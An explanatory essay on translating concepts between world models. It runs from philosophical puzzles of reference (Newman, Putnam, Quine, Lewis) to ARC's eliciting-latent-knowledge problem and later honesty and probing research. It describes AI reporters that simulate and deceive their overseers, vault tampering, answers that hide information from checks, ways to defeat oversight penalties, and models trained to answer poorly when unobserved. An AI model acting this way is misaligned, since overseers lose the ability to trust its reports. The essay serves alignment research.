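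In the old model, the goal of standing at the right end has utilities (0, 0, 0, 1), and multiplying them by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) in the new model. The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc tested only this goal, but the same matrix can translate others.

| New location | "Stand at the right end" | "Stand in the second location from the left" | "Stand anywhere between the ends" |
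|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing anywhere between the ends also carries over cleanly (0.999 is a rounding error). The goal of standing in the second location from the left does not, because the middle location gets a value of about 0.5. The second location from the left was also the third from the right in the old corridor, but these descriptions fit two different locations in the new one, much as whales live in water but have no gills.

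The value of 0.5 is a compromise between two old locations, only one of which satisfied the goal. It does not reflect uncertainty about where the agent is standing. If the agent can reach location 2, it will go there and the compromise makes no difference. But if location 2 is hard to reach, the agent will be roughly indifferent between standing in the middle for certain and tossing a coin between location 2 and the right end. Nothing in the programmers' original goal supports treating these options as about equally good. The programmers may never have considered a corridor with five locations, in which case there is no fact about what the middle should be worth.

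The split also makes the simulation less accurate. If the agent moves right from the middle in the new model, it certainly arrives at location 4. In the simulation through the old model, it starts in old location 2 or 3 with about equal probability, and so arrives in old location 3 (probability 0.503) or 4. De Blanc's reverse map sends old location 3 to new location 4 with a probability of 0.715, and old location 4 to the right end. The simulation therefore gives new location 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or 0.36, and the error for this one move is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02.

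De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the end locations but not of the middle one, which comes back as itself with a probability of 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36. An overseer can treat a poor round trip like this as a warning that a concept has no clear counterpart, but a good one would not show that the translation is right, because a map that swapped left and right could do equally well.

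De Blanc acknowledged that his method is impractical for large models. A model with 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states, and φ needs a column for every new state. Applying the method to a person and a machine would also require a complete model of how the person expects the world to behave, which nobody has written down. He also suggested a different formulation with a single model, in which the programmers give utilities for only some of the states (the judged cases) and the agent has to generalise to the rest.

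### What keeps left from right

The total depends on the names of actions and sensor readings, but not on the names of states. "Move right" is the same action in both models, and "right end" is the same reading, because both models belong to one agent with one body.

Suppose these shared labels were missing. The sensor reports only "end" or "not end", and nobody knows which action in the old model corresponds to which action in the new one. We can then reverse φ, so that the new left end maps to the old right end and so on, and pair "left" in one model with "right" in the other. If *R* is the matrix that reverses the order of the locations, then

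$$R\,T^{L}R = T^{R},$$

so every simulated move is as accurate as before and the total does not change. With this mirror-image map, the goal "stand at the right end" would send the agent to the left end.

Restoring either set of labels rules out the mirror-image map. If the sensor distinguishes the ends, the map predicts "left end" where the agent sees "right end". If the actions are labeled again, the map predicts that an agent at the right end will leave it by moving right, but the agent stays put. In both cases the map gives the true outcome zero probability, so the divergence is infinite.

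An agent that has to learn its whole ontology can still have such an anchor. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The agent has to work out which objects exist, what properties they have, how they behave and what earns a reward. It knows from the start which actions are available, but not what they do. If it later replaces one theory of the objects with another, both theories will refer to the same actions.

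An overseer and an AI system share much less. De Blanc left open how to translate a goal after an agent's sensors or motors are replaced, and a person and a language model have never had the same sensors or motors. They do share words, but the overseer is still trying to find out whether those words mean the same thing to both.

### Newman's objection

Without any such anchor, structure determines far less than the corridor suggests. The mathematician Max Newman proved this in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between members of one system exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners. Newman's example, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), is a group of people and a diagram with a dot for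 each person and a line between any two who know each other. The people and the dots need not be alike in any other way.

Newman took Russell to be claiming that some relation among the things in the world has a certain structure. But any collection with the right number of things has such a relation. Suppose five cups are scattered around a kitchen. We can list them in any of 120 orders and call two cups "next to" each other if they are neighbours on the list. The cups then have the same structure as the five-location corridor. We therefore learn only how many things there are from Russell's claim.

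Newman considered the reply that a relation invented by making a list is not a real one. He imagined four objects, with a relation defined by listing the pairs it connects: the first object with each of the others, and no other pair. If we name the first object *a* and the others α, β and γ, this becomes the relation of having names from different alphabets, which is real, although trivial. Russell's defenders would then have to say that the structure belongs to an important relation, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they connect. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being close together in space and time.

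In the corridor, the agent's own actions provide the directly known relation. If we know how each model's states are connected but not which action is which, the only serious alternative to the correct matching is its mirror image. If we can also choose what counts as a move, any five things can be made to match the corridor. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) similarly distinguishes two readings of Newman. If a theory requires only that some relations or other satisfy it, it amounts to a claim about how many things there are. If it specifies a particular structure, it gives a great deal of information about how objects are related, though not about which objects they are.

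Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, propose anchoring structure in physical relations that people can experience, an idea they take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. This works well for everyday things such as cups and corridors. But a system that models a sea through flows of energy and nutrients may use many relations that no person can experience, and the overseer would need a longer chain of evidence for those.

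### Cats, cherries and rabbits

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to whole languages. Take a true description of the world and exchange two objects, say a cat called Tibbles and a cherry. Let "Tibbles" refer to the cherry, let "cat" apply to the cherry and to every cat except Tibbles, and adjust all the other words in the same way. "Tibbles is a cat" is still true, because the thing that the name now refers to is one of the things that "cat" now applies to. "Tibbles is on the mat" is true as well, because "on" now relates the cherry to the mat. In general, if π is any reshuffling of the objects, *a* is an object and *P* is the set of things a word applies to, then

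$$\pi(a)\in\pi(P)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad a\in P.$$

Putnam reshuffles which objects words refer to and reinterprets the relations to match, so every sentence keeps its truth value. A large enough reshuffling can make "cat" refer to cherries. His argument doesn't need a symmetrical world, whereas the mirror-image map worked only because a corridor is symmetrical.

Putnam did not believe that "cat" might really refer to cherries. As PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains, he meant the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that the world is as it is, however anyone describes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Putnam argued that realists must either hold that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or accept that ordinary words like "cat"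 are massively indeterminate. He himself held that people using a language cannot raise the question of what "cherry" refers to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism* describes his answer as being that "cherry" refers to cherries, and that nobody can step outside every language to ask for more. This may reassure a speaker about her own words, but an overseer interpreting a machine's internal states has to begin outside the machine's language.

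Quine's rival interpretations are less outlandish than Putnam's. A linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and naturally translates it as "rabbit". But the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of rabbits. Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes Quine's observation that a speaker would agree in the same situations whichever meaning the word had. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "is the same as". If she translates it as "is part of the same animal as", the speaker's answers will also fit the translation "undetached rabbit part".

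In practice, linguists choose "rabbit" as the translation. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine explained that they assume a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. He insisted that this assumption gives the choice no objective basis.

The choice could affect how a machine behaves. A system that maximises the number of fish in a harbour and a system that maximises the number of year-long fish stages will always agree about whether a fish is present. But the second system gains as much from one fish that lives for two years as from two fish that each live for one. Quine could reply that a complete reinterpretation would also change the meaning of the counting words, so the behaviour would stay the same. But if an engineer mistranslated "fish" and left the counting words alone, the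 behaviour could change.

### Interpretations that make the teacher right

The same freedom exists when engineers train a translator on an overseer's answers. Training searches for a reading of the machine's internal states that makes those answers true. A scrambled reading that connects "fish" to the machine's state for buoys scores as well as the correct one if it fits the answers equally well. It scores better if it happens to match a mistake the overseer made.

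In logic, a sentence is true in a model if it is true under a particular assignment of things to words. Almost any consistent set of sentences is true under some assignment, so requiring a translator to be honest isn't enough if honesty means only never reporting a sentence as true when it is false under the chosen assignment. When people translate between human languages, a speaker can object that she meant something else, but a translator gets no such correction from a network's activations.

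A larger system has more internal features that could match an overseer's judgments by chance. Suppose a system has a million features, and each is on in half of all cases, independently of the others. An overseer who has judged eight animals should expect about 3,900 features to match her answers by chance. If she judges twenty, she should expect about one. Real features are not independent, and a translator can combine them, so these figures only illustrate how quickly extra answers reduce the number of chance matches and how quickly extra features increase it.

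Collecting more answers and preferring simple readings will eliminate most accidental fits, since few things in the world have exactly the same structure. Deliberate fits are harder to eliminate. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one. A translator could in principle work out what the overseer would answer, then construct a reading of the machine's states that makes that answer true. It would give the same reports as a human simulator, although each report would technically be a translation.

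### Probabilities between words

One reply to this kind of worry is Armstrong's point that patterns among symbols are evidence about their meaning. For example, the presence of fur suggests that "gavagai" means a rabbit and not a meal. That inference depends on knowing the speaker's word for fur, which Armstrong calls "snark". But if we already suspect that "gavagai" means rabbit, a word that nearly always applies at the same time becomes more likely to mean "fur".

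Two words are not enough to fix a translation, because "fish" and "scales" are related in much the same way as "rabbit" and "fur". Each further word adds probabilities to match, and in a large vocabulary few sensible alternatives are likely to fit them all. But matching probabilities can't rule out Putnam's reshuffled interpretations, which leave every probability unchanged. It also can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong thinks the two mean the same thing for prediction, although people can use language to imagine a difference and explain it to others.

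He gives another example that is closer to an overseer's difficulty. Someone who has seen only white rabbits might use "gavagai" to mean "white rabbit", or she might use it to mean "rabbit" and believe that all rabbits are white. She would behave in much the same way in both cases until she saw a brown rabbit.

### Eligible meanings

David Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argues that the mistake is to assume that our words refer to whatever would make our theories true. This is a reasonable account of how people add a word to a language that already has meaning, as when a detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. But if all words got their reference this way at once, any consistent theory would be true of any world with enough things in it. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument.

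Something else must therefore limit what words can refer to. Putnam objected that any proposed limit is just more theory, which can itself be reinterpreted. If someone suggests that "cat" must refer to whatever causes people to say "cat", a new interpretation can change what "causes" refers to as well. Lewis answered that the proposal requires cats to actually cause people to say "cat", rather than requiring a sentence about causes to come out true. Similarly, in the corridor, adding the sentence "both models have the same actions" to each model would not rule out the mirror image, but connecting both models to the same two buttons would.

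Lewis preferred a limit that depends on the things themselves. Most possible collections of things are arbitrary, like a set that contains some coffee, a sparrow and a left shoe. A few follow objective similarities and differences in nature, and Lewis held that these are more eligible to be meant. The properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other properties are less eligible the longer it takes to define them in those terms. Cats rank far below quarks but far above a mixture of cats and cherries. Silver things rank above metal things, which rank above green things, which rank above "grue" things. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what people say true and giving their words eligible referents.

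If Lewis is right, the state for buoys is no longer a serious candidate for "fish". Closer candidates remain, and he concedes in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He also accepts that a word can refer equally to two things that have much in common. His example, from Hartry Field, is Newton's word "mass", which could refer to either of two quantities in relativity, rest mass or relativistic mass. An agent with a goal about Newtonian mass would face the same kind of choice as the agent that wanted to stand in the second location from the left.

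Williams (2005) argues in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that the appeal to eligibility has severe limitations. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* replies that Lewis's theory, correctly interpreted, escapes Williams's challenges, and that on this theory "use plus naturalness" is only a rough guide to what a word means.

For two different models of the world, a condition that Drobňák identifies is more important. We can compare how natural several candidate meanings are only if all their definitions start from the same fundamental properties. Suppose a language has the basic words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is "grue" with the colours exchanged. In that language "grue" needs no definition, while "green" needs a long one that mentions the date. An overseer and a machine with different basic variables could likewise each have concepts that are simple in their own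 terms and contrived in the other's. Lewis would take the fundamental properties from physics, but nobody can define "fish" in terms of mass and charge. In practice, engineers measure simplicity in a language they choose. Research on natural latents, which are variables that different models of the same data would share under certain conditions, aims to make the results depend less on that choice.

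### The history of a term

Scrambled interpretations also leave out how a term came into use. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. A model's structure does not contain this information. Someone who saw a simple model of the solar system without its labels might take it for a model of an atom.

Engineers can keep a similar record for a neural network by saving copies of it during training and noting what it was learning from when a new internal state appeared. If a state first appeared while the network was training on photographs of fish, and they can follow it through the rest of training, "buoy" is a poor translation. In the corridor, a record of which state each model was in at one moment when the agent stood at the right end would be enough to rule out the mirror image.

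This approach has gaps too. Rabbits and rabbit stages are present on the same occasions, so a record of those occasions cannot distinguish them. Lewis thought causal theories of reference often work but not always, and preferred to treat causes as part of the description that fixes what a word refers to. Training may also reorganise a network's internal states so thoroughly that nobody can trace a state from one saved copy to the next. The overseer then faces an ontological crisis of her own, because her labels apply to states the network no longer has.

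## Learning the translation from an overseer's answers

An overseer who cannot trace a network's states back through its training can instead train a translator on questions she can answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when she cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this plan and looked for ways it could fail. They use "latent knowledge" to mean information that a model uses internally but may not reveal in its output.

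### The vault and the diamond

In the example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate well. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating.

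People cannot follow many of these action sequences, so they judge a plan by its video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera can look as good on video as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras make such plans harder to find, but the search may still find one that fools every camera.

The predictor, however, can get the video right only if it accounts for the tampering, so its internal states should contain the information people need. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which is trained to translate those states into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

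Training the reporter requires cases in which people are sure of the answer. A weaker AI system could supply these by operating the vault using only actions that people understand and tampering only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly about plans that nobody understands. This is plausible because the predictor already has to infer what is happening, and translating that into human terms may be the most natural way to answer.

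### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see what else training could produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the overseer each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each value of a variable given the values of the variables that point to it. The two nets may contain different variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the overseer has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

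Let *z* be the state of the predictor's variables and *o*(*z*) the video and actions that the overseer would see. Two reporters are then possible:

$$t_{\text{direct}}(z)=A\big(c(z)\big),\qquad t_{\text{sim}}(z)=A\big(P_H(s\mid o(z))\big).$$

The direct translator uses *c* to set the overseer's variables from the predictor's. In the diamond example, *c* finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses *P*<sub>H</sub>, the probability that the overseer would give to each state *s* of her own model after seeing the video and the actions. Both use *A* to get the answer to the question.

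| What happens | What the camera shows | Overseer's reliable answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crooked photograph | Diamond, with the photograph's edge visible | no | no | no |
| A thief hides the theft by a method nobody understands | Diamond | none | no | yes |

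The two reporters agree on every case that the overseer can judge, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error on the training cases that training is meant to reduce. This is a case of underdetermination because the diamond is either in the vault or not, but the training loss can't distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider only questions that have a definite answer, as this one does. They count a strategy as a failure only if the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong and the predictor's states contain the right one.

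Human mistakes make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the training set has 1,000 cases, and in three of them a thief fools the overseer, who answers that the diamond is safe. The simulator reproduces all 1,000 answers, while the translator gives the true answer in those three cases and training counts each one as an error. Engineers could reduce the problem by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, and by training an AI critic to point out what people might have missed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry more that the simulator and the translator score equally well even when people make no mistakes.

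### Better-informed overseers

They look for solutions by playing a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a world where it would fail. That world only has to be possible, not likely, because they want a strategy that works however capable AI systems become.

One proposal is to have the vault's operator supply the answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A simulator of that observer would therefore give the wrong answer. But training could instead produce a simulator of a better observer who checks all hundred. That simulator would match the operator's answers and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

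AI assistants might teach people that physics, but for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than any process that leads to human understanding. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited resources, the network could continue to predict more accurately than even the best-informed people, and a simulator of those people would have the same gaps in knowledge as they do.

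Engineers could also search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions of the video. The best model for that purpose might have no variable for a diamond. People who adopted such a model could predict the video but would no longer know how to answer the question about the diamond.

### Physical, abstract and messy mismatches

Christiano and colleagues call the task of connecting such a model to human concepts "ontology identification". The easiest mismatch to imagine is one where people think in terms of solid objects and the machine represents the world as atoms or fields. The researchers find this mismatch a useful source of examples but don't think it very likely.

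A machine could also use more abstract concepts than people do. It might predict long-term social change from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Someone could in principle derive facts about individuals from those principles, but training might more easily produce a reporter that predicts what people would say.

They are "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human ones, and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all. As evidence, they note that researchers who look inside large language models recognise some of the computations but cannot interpret many others. The skull network that broke a picture's symmetries into tangled pieces may be a small example. If much of a machine's computation is like this, there may be no short explanation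 of what its states mean in human terms. It would then be hard to tell whether its answers come from those states or from a prediction of what a person would say.

### Five penalties and how they fail

If the overseer's answers cannot separate the two reporters, engineers can add a penalty for some feature of the human simulator. Training then minimises

$$J(r)=L(r)+\lambda R(r),$$

where *L* is the loss of reporter *r* on the overseer's answers, *R* is the penalty and λ sets its strength. The direct translator comes out ahead if

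$$\lambda\,(R_{\text{sim}}-R_{\text{direct}})>L_{\text{direct}}-L_{\text{sim}}.$$

If the overseer made no mistakes, the right-hand side is zero and any advantage is enough. If the overseer made three mistakes in 1,000 cases and the loss is the share of wrong answers, the left-hand side has to exceed 0.003.

Penalising complexity is an obvious way to favour a direct translator over a human simulator, but it can favour the simulator instead when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor. However, the human model has a fixed size, and the translation can get longer as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues demonstrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours,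 a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step.

Suppose people in this world can see only how many live cells each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains. They recognise objects by how these counts change; one kind of object, for example, moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. To report where an object is, the direct translator must store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, and a pattern that fills a block can take up to a million bits, one for each cell. The simulator needs only the people's coarse rules about how objects behave. As the patterns grow, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of the people's rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler for large enough objects.

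Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the simulator must work out what a person would infer from the whole video, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator's work adds up even if it does only a little on each. The simulator may then be faster if the inferences people make in the training cases are fairly easy. Harder cases help only if they slow the simulator more than the translator, and some, such as an encrypted message, could be too hard for both. Christiano and his co-authors leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could make direct translation reliably faster.

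Engineers could also penalise reporters that rely on results the predictor works out late. The predictor can establish that a thief takes the diamond before it establishes what the camera will show at the end, so a direct translator can answer early, while a simulator needs the finished video. But the predictor can sometimes establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true. Suppose a thief first tampers undetectably with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if the theft would also go unnoticed. After the tampering, people will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the theft happens. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point finishes sooner than one that waits to find out about the theft.

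A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with almost any other predictor. The simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with every predictor that represents them in the same way. Engineers could penalise reporters for working with many predictors, but a simulator avoids this penalty if it also stores a description of the right predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. This description is short when the predictor is simple. For the Game of Life, it needs only the rules above, however many cells the predictor tracks.

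The remaining penalty compares a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a pattern of memory access looks harmless to people but often leads to tampering. When the pattern occurs, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the cases. People would assign 1 per cent to each event, so when they see a diamond that looks safe, they consider tampering and defence equally likely.

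| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both together | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

According to the simulator's answers, tampering and defence almost never happen together. This pattern comes from the way people reason, not from anything in the vault, because someone who has one explanation for a safe-looking diamond doesn't need the other. An overseer could look for such patterns and penalise them.

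A dishonest reporter could pass this check by adjusting its answers until the pattern disappeared. It would need information about where the human model goes wrong, which it could get from a model of intermediate size. If the human model has *N* variables, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor a trillion times *N*, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than a direct translator.

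These counterexamples show only that each penalty could fail in some possible world, which doesn't mean it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the problem hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that even the worst case has a solution at perhaps 50 per cent.

### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Most entries explored approaches that the organisers had already considered, but several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to them.

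One winning idea was to require a reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief carries out a series of thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera, which takes one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. By the tenth theft the screen goes up between two frames of the video, and people notice nothing. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, but when asked whether the stolen object is still there, the simulator jumps from "no" to "yes". To penalise such jumps, engineers have to measure how much the world differs between cases, and the change in the predictor's state may be a poor measure. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" hardly changes its state but makes it describe a very different world.

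Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal states. A human simulator could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. Even if engineers fixed the wording, the simulator could encode information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

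Others proposed starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer, then improving the predictor in small steps and updating the reporter each time. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire a second way of predicting alongside the first. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that tracks cells might also start to track whole moving objects. The reporter would then have to learn an entire new translation at once, and simulating a person may be simpler than that. It could end up translating one part of the predictor honestly and simulating a person for the other.

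Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that the reporter would extend the series to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models. During training, the model receives labels for the quality of oversight, which varies. At deployment, it is asked for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The Center's objection to the prize entries applies here too. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model may learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the data but can still be fooled. The labels could prevent this, but the model may then behave badly when it receives a label that never occurred in training.

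### Honesty in causal diagrams

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove that a class of training strategies cannot guarantee an honest system. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

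One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine, written *Y*, affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers observe it. The developers cannot compare an answer about sunshine with the sunshine itself, so the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to the utility.

An agent, in this framework, is a function that takes any change in the environment's probabilities and returns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers. It is robustly capable if it always returns the best possible policy. Let *M*\* be the true model of the environment, *M*<sup>A</sup> the agent's own model and *pa*<sup>D</sup> what the agent observes. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y* in reality. It is honest if, for every other possible value *ŷ*,

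$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid pa^D)\ \ge\ \Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid pa^D).$$

An honest answer is the agent's own best guess. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 60 per cent and rain and fog 20 per cent each, the honest answer is "sunshine", even if the day turns out to be foggy. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide once an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle the question. Under these conditions, developers who can tell which answers are true can reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

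The other theorems concern developers who cannot always judge correctly. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every training label right. A system that finds faults and a system that predicts the engineer's verdict will score equally well, but they will give different answers about code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favor any one of the agents that perform best on the training cases, it may produce either system. Friedl and his co-authors prove this for any evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

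The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the result. The theorem for a faultless evaluator rules out certainty that a system is honest, but it does not establish how likely a dishonest system is. It also applies only if training has no tendency to select one agent over another that behaves equally well. The penalties of Christiano and colleagues are attempts to create such a tendency, and a method that examines an agent's internal states might create one too.

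Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so the human simulator can arise even when the two sides share all their concepts. A mismatch in concepts could still make the simulator more likely. With shared variables, a direct translator only has to look up the answer, so a preference for simple reporters would probably favour it. In the Game of Life, the translation was long because the people and the predictor represented the world in different terms.

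### Weak supervisors and strong models

The proofs don't establish which kind of reporter real training tends to produce. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced an experimental approach called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small language model stands in for the human and produces the training data, while a large one stands in for the superhuman system (*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, 2025). If the large model learned only to imitate the small one, it would do no better. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that Burns and colleagues found the large model consistently did better than the small one.

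That is encouraging, but later theory suggests the improvement may depend on a limitation of the large model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes earlier work that establishes such gains when the strong model can't fit the weak one's mistakes, and other work in which the gain is larger when the two models fit each other less well. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about predictable mistakes concerns the opposite situation, in which the agent can learn the evaluator's errors. A language model may find human errors especially easy to learn because it has trained on so much human writing. A large model that improves on a small one's labels is therefore only weak evidence that a superhuman system would improve on a person's.

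Later studies try to make better use of weak supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves out labels likely to do harm, and notes that existing methods are still far from recovering everything the strong model can do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains on several weak models and learns which of them to rely on. It tests this on image classification, text classification and human preferences between texts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of supplying its own. The paper reports improvements on tests of reasoning and alignment, and argues that criticising is easier for a weak model than labelling or judging.

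### Looking for truth inside the network

Other researchers read the model's internal states instead of its answers, using a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 on "quirky" models. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. This supports the idea that a network can contain information that its output leaves out. But a probe trained on an overseer's answers could still pick up what people believe instead of what is true, just as a reporter could.

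An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, needs no answers from an overseer. It appends "yes" to one copy of a question and "no" to another, then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property, because if "yes" is correct then "no" is not, but other features have it too. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character, Alice, thinks the answer is. A probe that detects agreement with Alice also gives the two copies confident and opposite scores, whether or not Alice is right. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can fail in this way.

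*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) runs harder tests on a wider range of methods. Some of the methods use no labels. Others use labels only for an easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result carries over to a harder one. The tests use Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which newer models have long overtaken.

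| Difficulty | Test material | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature is more prominent than truth | Solutions to maths problems, some with an approving character, extra punctuation or a changed tense; political statements; comments on news sites | 8B |
| Nearly all training examples are of one kind | Computer commands, of which 50, 99 or 100 per cent are safe | 8B and 70B |
| Nearly all training examples are of one kind | Maths solutions, of which anywhere from none to all are correct | 8B |
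| Some questions have no definite answer | Maths solutions mixed with political claims about what ought to be | 70B |

Every existing method did significantly worse on this material than on data without these difficulties. With the political statements, most methods picked out the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and mixing methods that use no labels with methods that use labels for easy examples. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

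The tests were easier than an overseer's real task in one respect. A probe trained without labels separates statements into two groups but does not show which group is true, so the researchers chose whichever labeling better matched the correct answers. An overseer without those answers would need another way to choose.

The political claims come closest to cases that nobody can judge. They have no objective answer, so the researchers wanted a method to give them middling scores. This tests whether a method can identify questions with no objective answer, but not whether it can answer questions whose answers people don't know.

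### Experiments whose answers somebody knows

All of these studies test only cases that the experimenters could judge. The experimenters withhold the correct answers from the method and then use them to score it. *MechELK* (2026), which looks for latent knowledge among a network's internal features, likewise measures what share of its answers match known ones. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the experimenters planted the secrets they were trying to extract.

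Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) imitate the vault more closely in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They train models to give poor answers only when the models judge that the overseer doesn't know the right answer.

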